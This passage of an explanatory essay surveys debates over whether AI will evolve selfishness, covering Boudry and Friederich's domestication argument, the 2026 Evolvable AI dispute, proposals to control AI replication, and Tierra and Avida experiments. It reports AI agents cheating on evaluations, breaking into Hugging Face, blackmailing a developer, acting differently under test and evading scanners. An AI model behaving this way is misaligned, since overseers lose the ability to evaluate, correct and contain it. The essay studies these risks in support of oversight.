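AI development can also take larger steps than biological evolution. Most genetic changes are small, although a single mutation can occasionally give an animal an extra limb. An engineer can replace a whole architecture at once and may be able to predict roughly what will happen. Aircraft designers, for example, improved their planes partly by trial and error and partly by understanding aerodynamics. Engineers can therefore move directly to a very different design that a biological population couldn't reach through small improvements.

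A third difference is that AI developers borrow freely from other lineages, whereas animals get nearly all their genes from their parents. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection "loses traction" as lines of descent become tangled. That may be true of neat family trees, but borrowing can also spread a trait faster. Bacteria, for example, often pass genes for antibiotic resistance to other species. If one company discovered a profitable but dangerous way of training AI, its competitors could copy it.

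Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is whether intelligent agents direct the evolution, which is not one of Godfrey-Smith's five dimensions. People can direct evolution by introducing changes on purpose or by choosing which variants to keep. Choosing matters more, because a breeder can decide which dogs reproduce even when the mutations are random.

### What dog breeding shows

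Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He relies on Lewontin's conditions to show that AIs will undergo natural selection, but breeding also meets those conditions. His argument that natural selection tends to produce selfishness relies on what happens in the wild, where selection is blind, meaning that no one with foresight chooses which variants reproduce. His conclusion about AIs follows only if their selection will also be blind.

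Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference does not affect whether a population evolves, but it greatly affects what the population evolves into.

A wild dog that takes food from others may raise more pups, but a pet dog that bites a child may be put down, and if it isn't, its owner is unlikely to breed from it. Over many generations, this has favoured gentler dogs. The result depends on what breeders want, though, and people who wanted fierce fighting dogs bred those too.

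Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI models are much more domesticated than cats. OpenAI's staff decided to build and release GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by copying itself and competing with other models. Some developers do let programs mutate and compete, but they still decide which results to use.

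The charge holds against the general claim that natural selection produces selfishness. It doesn't answer Hendrycks's other argument, that competition would make the breeders themselves prefer ruthless AIs, such as ones that break the law without getting caught. Breeders who select for ruthlessness will get it, as breeders of fighting dogs did. The reply therefore works only if developers and customers want well-behaved AIs and can recognise them.

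### Whether market competition makes selection blind

Competition can produce a bad outcome that no company intended, so a market might select AIs almost as blindly as nature does. Boudry and Friederich reply that two industries became safer while companies competed. One is air travel, where airlines that seem careless about safety lose customers. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline.

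Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting accidents, although critics once predicted that the race to build cheap reactors would erode safety. Some analysts now think its safety rules are too strict.

Boudry and Friederich consider two ways AI might be different. One is its range of uses. Nuclear regulators can focus on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI could help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate power in a few hands or do something nobody has thought of. Boudry and Friederich reply that so many uses will also lead to many kinds of testing and regulation, each of which selects for something people want. They see no reason the range of uses should favour selfishness.

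The other difference is that engineers understand planes and reactors far better than they understand neural networks. But breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing what genes were. They sometimes got nasty surprises, such as potatoes that became poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated. Boudry and Friederich conclude that selection isn't blind just because people don't understand what they are selecting.

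A more serious difference is who suffers the harm. Passengers choose airlines partly for their own safety, but a company can profit from a ruthless AI that harms only people outside the company. Customers can't select against harm they neither suffer nor notice. The airline industry could also learn from the Lockerbie bombing, which killed 270 people. If people lost control of AI, they might not get the chance to improve the next version.

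Rules were also responsible for much of the safety in both industries. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this, and claim only that competition need not erode safety where regulation is strict, companies are legally liable or customers demand safety. Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as strictly as aviation, so the comparison supports his remedy about as well as it supports their reply.

Even so, a product can be unsafe without being selfish, like a reactor that melts down because it was badly built. In a blog post about the paper, Boudry accepts that companies in a race may release dangerous and untested AI, but doubts that they would accidentally breed selfish AI. He doubts that countries would either, because even a hostile government has no use for an AI that ignores its orders.

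Part of this disagreement is about the word "selfish". Hendrycks uses it regardless of intentions, whereas Boudry and Friederich reserve it for AIs that aim for their own survival, and perhaps reproduction, whatever their designers want. An addictive app could be selfish in his sense but not in theirs. It could do a lot of damage, but it wouldn't resist being switched off.

### Whether AIs could deceive their breeders

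Dogs can't work out what their breeders are looking for, but a capable AI might, and could then fake good behaviour, as Hendrycks fears.

Boudry and Friederich give two answers. The first is that a deceptive AI must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how AIs become selfish. The second is that a Darwinian process would need many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, with developers never managing to reverse the trend. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. They accept that a deceptive AI might cause a catastrophe in some other way, and that it would be little consolation that natural selection wasn't the cause.

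The first answer is correct about where selfishness comes from, but selection only makes existing traits more or less common. A few AIs might start behaving badly for an unrelated reason, such as a flaw in their training. The outcome then depends on whether testing removes them.

A simple calculation shows how this could go either way. Suppose that some models secretly cheat, and that cheating makes them look better, so developers build a fraction *a* more successors from them than from honest models. Suppose also that testers catch and discard a fraction *c* of the cheats in each generation and never discard an honest model by mistake. The ratio of cheats to honest models is then multiplied in each generation by

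(1 + a)(1 − c).

If cheating brings 20 percent more successors and testers catch 10 percent of the cheats, the ratio of cheats to honest systems grows by 8 percent per generation and doubles in about nine generations. If testers catch 25 percent, the ratio shrinks by 10 percent per generation. It stays constant if they catch one cheat in six. Testers therefore don't need to be perfect, which favours Boudry and Friederich. But the cheats that survive are the hardest to catch, so the share caught, *c*, may fall over time unless the tests improve.

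In *What Does AI Want?*, an essay related to a commentary he published in 2026, Boudry also argues that real deception requires something to gain. A moth whose wings mimic something else needn't know what it is doing, but its genes become more common if the trick works. He says a language model in use has no such stake, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

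This is probably true of most single conversations, but not of a model's whole development. Training strengthens behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that only looks good. Companies also keep and build on the models that users like. If a false answer pleases a user more than a true one, the model that gave it may well have more successors. This is much like the feedback that Boudry describes in moths, although here people do the selecting.

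### Military AI and feral AI

A domesticated animal can still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich give the example of the American Bully XL, a dog that people have bred for aggression and that sometimes attacks its owner. An army could breed AIs to be as lethal as possible while keeping full control of which ones it built. Such weapons would be domesticated in the technical sense, and might also be obedient. They could kill many people, but as long as they obeyed orders, they would be machines that people used against other people, and AI would not be replacing humanity.

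Letting the weapons breed themselves would be more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a "Robotic Park" where millions of robots fight for control of a factory behind a huge wall. The winners use the factory to build more robots like themselves, and each generation is deadlier. Selection inside the park would be blind, even though people had planned the park itself.

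Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that after many generations of competition for survival and resources, AIs might well seek dominance and resist being switched off. The same could happen if AIs went feral, meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that someone will cause this by mistake or on purpose. They conclude that people must always control which AIs are copied and which are discarded.

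This is a large concession, because domesticated AI would then be safe only while people keep control of it. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry even calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures. He finds this route to dangerous AI more credible than the argument that any intelligent system would protect itself to achieve its goals.

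Boudry and Friederich suggest one reason for hope, which is that intelligent AIs that escaped human control might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. They see this as part of a trend in which intelligence gradually takes over from natural selection, as it has with crops and livestock.

But foresight doesn't prevent selection between competitors. Companies plan carefully, and competition still drives many of them out of business. If many AIs planned their own successors, the ones whose plans led to the most copies would become the most common. And unless an AI cared about people, the successors it chose wisely by its own standards might not be good for them.

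### Selection for usefulness

The engineer Eric Drexler independently reached a similar view in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He points out that evolution selects whole organisms, which must stay alive long enough to reproduce. AI developers select parts and methods: parameters that reduce errors, architectures that learn efficiently, and training procedures that reliably produce useful systems. Training doesn't reward a system for its own survival.

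An animal that dies before reproducing passes on nothing, but a model that performs badly halfway through training still contributes, because its errors determine the next adjustment to it. Models also don't have to maintain themselves. One can sit on a disk for a year and then work as well as before. A single product may use dozens of models for a few seconds each, and it is hard to say which of them would be the individual that wants to survive.

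Drexler's January 2026 revision, *The Resource Frame*, recommends building on this. Some AIs could draw up plans for people to choose from, others could carry out the chosen plan with limited authority and resources, and others could monitor the results. He argues that he needs to show only that *some* highly capable systems can remain under control, while anyone who thinks dangerous independence is inevitable must show that it arises in all of them.

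That is a good answer to someone who claims inevitability, but Hendrycks's argument only requires dangerous AIs to spread further than safe ones. Even if safe designs exist, companies may not choose them, particularly if an AI that waits for human approval is slower than one that doesn't.

Drexler doesn't think AI is safe either. Language models learn from the writing of people who want to live, gain power and acquire things, and they can imitate these people's behaviour. This complicates the comparison with domestic animals, since breeders have never removed all of the wolf's traits from dogs, and developers train AIs on the writing of humans, who evolved by natural selection. Drexler thinks developers can change such learned habits more easily than a basic drive. He is more concerned about AIs that please people in harmful ways, as social media does when it holds users' attention by making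 them angry.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that animals have values because natural selection eliminated those that lacked them. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because bitterness often means poison. An AI has no body to maintain, and he writes that it would simply stop if the power failed. People select AIs for usefulness, which makes them submissive and "sycophantic", meaning they flatter users and agree with them too readily. He considers this a real danger because chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions and, in some cases, suicide.

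Heylighen cites Boudry and Friederich when he dismisses the idea that selfish AIs might try to overpower humanity, but they were more cautious and warned readers not to treat the risk as negligible. Heylighen also argues that an AI could never remove every obstacle to a goal, because there are too many possibilities. He estimates that even a game of chess has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves. But chess programs beat the best human players without examining them all. An AI that wanted to avoid being switched off wouldn't need a complete list of threats either, and might only need to deal with the few people able to switch it off.

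### Agents that cheated in 2026

In 2026, testers repeatedly caught AI agents cheating on tasks, and some agents worked against the people evaluating them. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to find out how the test was scored.

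This supports Drexler and Heylighen on one point. The agents were trying to get a good result on a task people had given them, which is roughly what their training had rewarded. They don't appear to have been fighting for survival or trying to leave descendants.

People may intend to select AIs for usefulness, but in practice they select for whatever their tests and ratings measure, which counts against the more comforting parts of the comparison with breeding. Flattery can earn a high rating from a user, and cheating can earn a high score on a test. Both happen because people don't measure exactly what they want, so there is little reason to expect that AIs will only flatter us. Heylighen recognises this problem, which researchers call reward hacking, but relies on better training and safeguards to control it. An AI can also harm others while trying to please one person. Heylighen gives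 the example of an AI that tries to save its user's job by blackmailing the user's boss.

A reader of Boudry's essay argued that the break-in had erased the boundary between domesticated and feral AI, because the agents evaded detection and kept their operation running without human help. That goes too far, because OpenAI still decided which models to train, keep and copy. A dog that slips its lead and bites a neighbour is out of control, but it isn't feral until it lives and breeds without people. Similarly, the agents would have been feral if they had set up copies of their own weights that kept running and multiplying without anyone's permission.

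## The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI as a major evolutionary transition

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become dangerously selfish if they reproduced without supervision. In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), that this might happen soon. Müller studies how viruses evolve, and Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels. Szathmáry helped to develop the theory of major evolutionary transitions, which are changes in what counts as an evolving individual, such as the step from single cells to multicellular organisms. The three think AI could bring about another such transition. Boudry replied that they overstated how close the danger was, which led to a further exchange in July.

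### Breeders and ecosystems

Evolvable AI (eAI) is AI whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". This means they meet Lewontin's three conditions of variation, heredity and differential fitness. Whole models could evolve this way, and so could smaller parts, such as the written instructions a model receives.

In what Müller and colleagues call the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and which variants reproduce. This is already common. For example, the program Promptbreeder makes many variations on an instruction, tests them on problems and uses the best to make the next batch. Another, AutoML-Zero, started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some central machine learning ideas. Boudry and Friederich would call both of these domesticated.

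In the ecosystem scenario, a variant becomes common by finding computers to run on, keeping control of them and avoiding removal, rather than by meeting criteria that people set. Müller and colleagues warn that selfish replication regularly produces cheats and parasites, as well as deceptive and manipulative behaviour, and that this happens even when the replicators are very simple. Their evidence comes largely from experiments in which small programs competed for computer memory. They consider this scenario more likely than the breeder scenario to end in catastrophe.

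They also think some current research is moving towards it. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of AI agents that write code. It picks an agent, has a language model produce a modified version, and tests whether the new version is worth keeping. Since the agents' job is coding, improvements can also make them better at modifying themselves.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that people chose the tests. In one, agents fix software bugs, and in the other they complete coding exercises. An agent's score largely determines whether it produces successors. He is right that this makes the system a breeder scenario, however much of the work it does by itself. It would become an ecosystem only if agents could reproduce without passing a test that people had set.

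### Why AI could evolve faster than organisms

Organisms generally don't pass on traits they acquire during life, so a weightlifter's children don't inherit her muscles. Organisms also mostly have to wait for random mutations to produce something useful, and most mutations aren't useful. AI systems could avoid both limits. Developers, or the systems themselves, can write what one system has learned into the parameters its successors receive. A language model can also look for a useful change deliberately instead of trying changes at random.

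Another advantage is that working parts can move between lineages, as resistance genes do among bacteria. One such part is an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's behavior, for instance by making it better at chemistry. Developers can add the same adapter to many copies of a model, or merge two models by combining their parameters. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), Müller and colleagues think a language model could predict which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, and then find code that provides them.

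If an AI needed ten separate abilities to survive without help, and a lineage took a year to develop each one, a lineage working alone would need ten years. Ten lineages that each developed a different ability and then shared them could have all ten after about a year. This assumes that the parts work together, which they often don't. For example, an adapter made for one model generally won't work with a model that has a different architecture.

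Faster evolution isn't dangerous in itself, and people who breed useful software would welcome it, but it would leave them less time to notice when something goes wrong.

### Why danger could come before human-level intelligence

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at all intellectual tasks. Müller and colleagues consider AGI an arbitrary threshold. They think a more important one may be the point at which AI systems are complex enough to evolve further complexity.

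Their best example is the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but can alter a mammal's behaviour in ways that help the virus spread. An infected dog may become aggressive and pass it on by biting. People also have weaknesses that something much simpler could exploit, such as a liking for sugar or a desire for affection. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier paper on the ethics of evolving robots, similarly argues that robots with the intelligence of animals could do serious harm, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

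Evolvable AI could also cause harm without intent. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes the paper's example of cyanobacteria, microbes whose photosynthesis released oxygen that made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier organisms. In HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the researchers warn that an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later take resources that people need to survive.

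These examples show that an unintelligent replicator can do great harm, which is enough to reject the idea that danger begins only with AGI, but they don't show that such a replicator would replace us. Rabies has never come close to wiping out mammals, and rats have eaten our grain for thousands of years without replacing us. The warning about resources assumes that people couldn't stop the system from growing.

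Müller and colleagues answer that imperfect attempts to stop an evolving population favour the members that are best at escaping. Suppose a million copies of a program are running on other people's computers, and 1,000 of them can hide from a security scanner. The scanner removes 99 percent of the others, leaving 9,990, so the share that can hide rises from 0.1 to about 9 percent. After a second scan, it is about 91 percent. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria in the same way. Boudry notes in Quillette that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox.

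But the two scans reduced the population from a million to about 1,100, so imperfect control can still be useful. It fails in the long run if the survivors can multiply again before anyone finds another way to remove them.

Breeding might also make AI harder to control. People bred cattle for more milk and maize for bigger cobs, which doesn't help either to escape, but developers breed AI for greater intelligence, which might help it escape. Boudry answers that after decades of improvement, chess programs far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. However, a chess program can only choose chess moves, while an agent that can write code and break into computers has some of the means to escape, even without a desire to dominate.

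### What would make AI a major transition

The cells of animals and plants descend from a merger of two microbes. One, an archaeon, gave rise to the nucleus, which contains most of the cell's genes. The other, a bacterium, became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and has lost most of its own genes. The two microbes once reproduced separately and could compete, but their descendants can now reproduce only as parts of a cell, so natural selection acts mainly on the whole cell.

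Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith described several such transitions in a 1995 book. Their list also includes changes in how living things store and transmit information, such as the change from RNA to DNA. According to Open Forum, only seven or eight transitions have occurred in nearly four billion years.

Müller and colleagues see early signs of another major evolutionary transition. AI systems are becoming more complex, adapters and merges are new ways of passing on traits, and teams of agents have begun to work as units. The researchers also identify two conditions that AI doesn't yet meet. People still maintain the systems, and developers' deployment rules still prevent open-ended evolution, in which new variants keep appearing with no limit set by people.

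The first condition is not necessary for evolution, since a virus evolves while relying on its host for nearly everything, but AI would have to meet it to continue without us. The second condition is more central to the theory, because a transition creates something that natural selection can act on.

A team of agents is still far from being an individual in this sense, because a company can move a model from one team to another or copy it by itself. The team would begin to resemble a cell if its members could be copied only together, and if new teams inherited the way earlier teams divided the work. Open Forum's article also points out that the signs in the paper occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, and concludes that they aren't yet evidence of a major transition.

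Szathmáry warned in his institute's statement of a transition "in which eAI will replace or at least dominate humans". The theory of major transitions doesn't imply this, because a new kind of individual can harm the older kinds, leave them alone or absorb them. Bacteria, for example, are still abundant more than a billion years after complex cells appeared, and many live inside animals.

### Rainey's proposal that humans and AI could merge

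Paul Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, examined the last of these possibilities in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). He imagines a society that requires everyone to carry a personal AI. When people have a child, they must copy the contents of their own AI to a new device for the child, who therefore inherits both their genes and what their AI has learned from them. If some combinations of person and AI led to more children than others, selection would act on the combination.

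A family could also hand down a hammer, but a hammer barely responds to its owner. An AI can learn from a person and immediately influence what that person does, so Rainey expects people and AI to come to depend on each other much faster.

He calls the rule about copying a scaffold, because it makes two separate things reproduce together before they have evolved a way to do so themselves. His group demonstrated the idea with red and green bacteria that were otherwise identical. They put mixtures of the two into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 mixtures and used two samples from each to start the next 60. When they chose at random, the green bacteria, which grew slightly faster, had taken over every mixture after 35 rounds. When they chose the mixtures closest to equal numbers of red and green, both colours survived.

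The experiment shows that selection on pairs can overcome competition within them. But the researchers did all the choosing and copying, so this was a breeder scenario. Rainey expects partners to evolve ways of staying together that eventually make the scaffold unnecessary, and computer models support this for microbes.

Time is a bigger obstacle for people. Thirty-five rounds took the bacteria 70 days, while 35 human generations would take almost nine centuries. An AI inherited at birth would be badly out of date by the time the child started school, and most people would want to replace theirs. If everyone switched to the same new product, children's AIs would be no more like their parents' than anyone else's, and selection would have little to act on. Rainey calls the transition "imminently realizable", which may be true of the copying rule, but evolution under that rule would be slow.

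Rainey (2026) has since described other routes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. In one, AI never reproduces but changes which people do well. In another, AI lineages reproduce independently and form partnerships with people. He also suggests that companies could become evolving individuals. A company might store its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI, copy the AI to a new site and recruit people to work with it. If the new companies resembled their parents, the market would favour those best at producing more. Companies could reproduce this way much faster than humans do, and they would probably train and keep the employees who followed the AI's instructions.

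In a merger, unlike a replacement, people would continue to exist and have children, but they might still lose control of their lives. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. In 2023 he also worried that governments or religious groups might alter what parents' AIs passed on. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a person and an AI could become one individual in evolution without forming a single mind. The person could then still have their own thoughts and interests, and it would matter how the partnership affected them.

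### How close AI is to evolving without breeders

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but called the paper's assessment of how close it is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry responded on his blog.

Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a breeder. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and share the result. Müller and colleagues wrote in their original paper that this looks more like ecology than farming, because many users and competitors affect which versions spread. Even if a developer selects for obedience, a social media platform may select for holding attention, and criminals may select for skill at hacking.

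Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred in different directions with no central plan. Their varied preferences made it less likely that all dogs would become alike. When someone breeds a harmful AI on purpose, Boudry blames that person's intentions, as he would blame a tobacco company for making cigarettes more addictive.

He is right that having many breeders is different from having none. But breeders can select for systems that no longer need them. A criminal who wants software that spreads widely and survives attempts to remove it has a reason to make it copy itself and vary. Once it did so reliably, the criminal's preferences would no longer matter.

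The reply also cites another kind of evidence that the danger is close: tests in which AI systems copied themselves. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability, but they say it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. For natural selection to occur, the copies would also need heritable differences that affected how well they spread. The tests therefore support the claim that one obstacle is being overcome, but they don't show how long the others will last.

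Boudry expects some AIs to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He thinks this would lead to an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has continued for decades without a true catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and that people would have obedient AIs to help hunt the feral ones.

Boudry's comparison with parasites is reassuring only if AI depends on people. A parasite that depends on one host species tends to disappear if it kills every member of that species, so the parasites we see today are mostly ones that didn't. An AI that needed people to run power stations would be in a similar position, but one that could maintain its own hardware would not. Boudry also notes an exception to the pattern, since our ancestors drove several large animals to extinction. He answers that those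 animals were no match for people, whereas feral AIs would face domesticated AIs. This defence requires the domesticated AIs to be at least roughly as capable as the feral ones and to stay loyal.

### Judging AI by its behaviour

Müller and colleagues also say that people will inevitably have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", the biologist's word for an organism's observable traits, as opposed to its genes. Testers can observe what an AI does but may not understand how it works, so they could miss a rare and disastrous failure.

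Suppose a system does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1 percent chance of revealing this. If customers give the system 100 million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but he repeats that breeders managed without knowing about genes. Their success shows that breeding can work without an understanding of the mechanism, but not that it is safe when a single failure could be catastrophic. A dog with an unexpectedly bad temper can bite a few people before its owner intervenes, whereas a similar fault in a widely used AI would be present in every copy.

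### Whether AI deceives people for its own benefit

Judging an AI by its behaviour would be even less reliable if it behaved well only during tests. Müller and colleagues wrote that AI systems already show "deceptive competence", and Boudry complained that they gave no reference. Their reply cites a report of an AI agent that blackmailed a software developer. They argue that deception gives an AI leverage over people, which it could use to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation.

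Boudry thinks this mistakes the appearance of deception for real deception. Language models learn from human writing, so they produce lies in situations where a person might lie, just as they produce declarations of love in a romance. He thinks real deception must benefit the deceiver, as the moth's mimicry benefits its genes, and he sees no such benefit for a language model in use.

He makes a related distinction between two meanings of "goal". An animal has lasting drives that it carries from one situation to another and a deep impulse to preserve itself, while a computer system has a narrow target that someone gave it. He says an AI with no instructions would sit there "until the end of time".

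This may be a fair description of what AI systems are like inside, but the reply's argument doesn't depend on their inner workings. If an AI blackmails someone into giving it access to more computers, it gains that access whether it has a drive of its own or is imitating a villain from a novel. If the access lets it make more copies, and the copies inherit the behavior, that behavior becomes more common. The behavior would then meet even Boudry's definition, because it would affect how many copies of the AI exist in the future.

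Boudry's better argument is that deception currently seems to reduce an AI's chances of having successors. When companies discover it, they retrain the model and select against the behaviour in later releases. This works against deception they can detect.

### Precaution and the comparison with Wuhan

Since nobody knows how close the danger is, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

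Boudry objects that precaution can itself do harm, because it counts the risks of a new technology and ignores the benefits. He blames it for the opposition to nuclear power that led people to burn more fossil fuels, causing tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. He also cites the countries that suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of rare blood clots, although by his account the vaccine prevented more clots than it caused. But he allows that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may need a special rule, as does the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle.

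The declaration is more modest than either side suggests. It recommends cost-effective measures, so costs and benefits still have to be compared, and nothing in it makes the worst case decisive. Requiring a person's approval before an AI copies itself to a new computer would be a very small burden for most users. Banning all evolutionary methods in AI research would be a much larger burden and harder to justify on the same grounds. Boudry himself supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about principle.

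Their last disagreement is over the original paper's question of whether we are approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that the virus that causes COVID-19, the disease first identified in Wuhan, came from a line that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood them. They agreed about the virus's history but said the similarity was that scientists already knew every conceivable route by which new animal diseases reach people, and that stricter rules could have restricted those routes.

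Boudry doubts this too. He expects it to be as hard to predict which feral AIs will cause trouble as it was to predict which virus would cause the next pandemic. Before 2020, many epidemiologists expected it to be influenza, and nobody could have predicted the particular mutations that made the new coronavirus so successful. A ban on markets that sell exotic animals would have lowered the risk without removing it.

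He is probably right that "every conceivable route" goes too far, but a rule doesn't have to eliminate a risk to be worthwhile, and people can restrict a general route without knowing exactly what it will lead to. If nobody can tell in advance which self-replicating AIs will be harmful, that is a reason to control replication in general.

### Proposals to control how AI reproduces

The paper's proposals correspond to the conditions for natural selection. To control replication, Müller and colleagues would require a person's approval before an AI could deploy itself or install itself on another computer. To control heredity, they would treat variants of a model as genetic material, record where adapters and merged models came from, and review them before use. To change the selection pressures, they would test routinely for deception, so that deceptive systems did worse than honest ones. They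 also recommend licences, audits, staged releases and ways for people to override a system.

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, human control of AI reproduction should be centralised, "absolute and complete". The argument is that any gap favours systems that can escape through it. But complete control is no longer possible for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall them. Regulators could at most make it harder for these models to obtain computers and money without a person's help.

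Keeping evolving systems in sealed test environments has a similar weakness. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) suggests that a deceptive system might persuade its testers that it is safe and then behave differently once released.

In a letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators couldn't yet apply these proposals, because they have no agreed way to tell when a system has become evolvable. They recommend an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines five properties:

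- whether the system can create copies or new instances of itself without a person
- whether changes to its prompts, memory, tools or parameters persist and pass to later versions
- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting its code or merging with another model
- whether anything selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding removal
- whether it can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or institutions

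The assessment covers the whole system because other parts can change even when the model's weights are fixed. Rana and Singh give the example of Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory as it works. Such an agent accumulates changes, but it starts a lineage only if it also produces copies that inherit them.

They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent, much as dog breeders keep pedigrees. They also want explicit conditions for release. An agent could not obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke each variant. Testers would check that the agent still accepted shutdown in unfamiliar situations.

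An auditor could check these conditions, but most of them limit what a system may do and don't measure how close it is to sustaining itself. Epidemiologists use a number that could help, the average number of new cases each case causes. For software, it would be the average number of lasting copies each copy sets up before someone removes it. If that number is 0.8, an outbreak that starts with 100 copies will die out after about 500 copies in total. If it is 1.2, each generation will be a fifth larger than the last until the copies run out of computers or people find a better way to stop them. Testers could estimate the number on an isolated network, but would have to repeat the test as new variants appeared.

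## What programs did when they were left to evolve

The experiments behind Müller and colleagues' warning about selfish replication used programs far simpler than today's AI. Boudry doesn't dispute that natural selection works in computers as well as in living things. For more than thirty years, researchers have let software copy itself, vary and compete. The results depended heavily on what the researchers rewarded, sometimes by accident.

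### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built a simulated computer called Tierra to see whether programs would evolve by themselves. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes how he put a single 80-instruction program into a memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. The program found its own beginning and end, reserved a free block of memory, copied itself there and started again. Each copy received a share of the processor's time. Once the memory was 80 percent full, Tierra began to delete programs, mainly the oldest and those that made the most errors. It also introduced a random error about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so some offspring differed from their parents.

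Early in a typical run, programs of only 45 instructions appeared. Ray's program found its parts by searching for the short patterns that labelled them, and a change to one bit could make the label on its copying routine match the one that marked its end. A program with this error measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring couldn't reproduce alone. But Tierra let programs run one another's code, although they couldn't overwrite it, so the short programs, which Ray called parasites, used their neighbours' copying routines.

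Programs of 79 instructions that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by parasites of 51 instructions that evaded the resistance. Then "hyper-parasites" evolved. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine took over the parasite's processor time and used it to copy the hyper-parasite instead. This drove the parasites to extinction. Some of the hyper-parasites' descendants shrank to 61 instructions and could reproduce only next to similar programs. Cheaters of 27 instructions then exploited this cooperation.

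Nobody planned any of this, so Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can evolve without intelligence. It is weaker evidence that exploiters replace everything else. When Ray put the 45-instruction parasite together with the original program, the two coexisted indefinitely, because the parasite couldn't reproduce without its host. But the hyper-parasites, which had their own copying routine, did eliminate a competitor.

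Ray set the conditions under which the programs evolved but gave them no target. When every program got the same amount of processor time, small ones had an advantage because they took fewer steps to copy. According to Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original. When Ray gave larger programs more time, the programs evolved to be larger, reaching more than 23,000 instructions in one run. Someone who designs an environment can therefore steer evolution without choosing which programs survive.

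None of these programs could leave Tierra, because real computers don't run its language. Ray chose this design partly for safety. He worried that programs evolving in ordinary machine code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate.

### Programs that behaved differently under test

Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, also starts with a hand-written program. Its programs earn extra processor time by completing calculations, which lets them reproduce faster. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to prevent this speedup so that he could study something else.

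Ofria made the system pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment. If the mutant reproduced faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise. The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and programs had evolved that stopped reproducing when they received those numbers but reproduced quickly outside the test.

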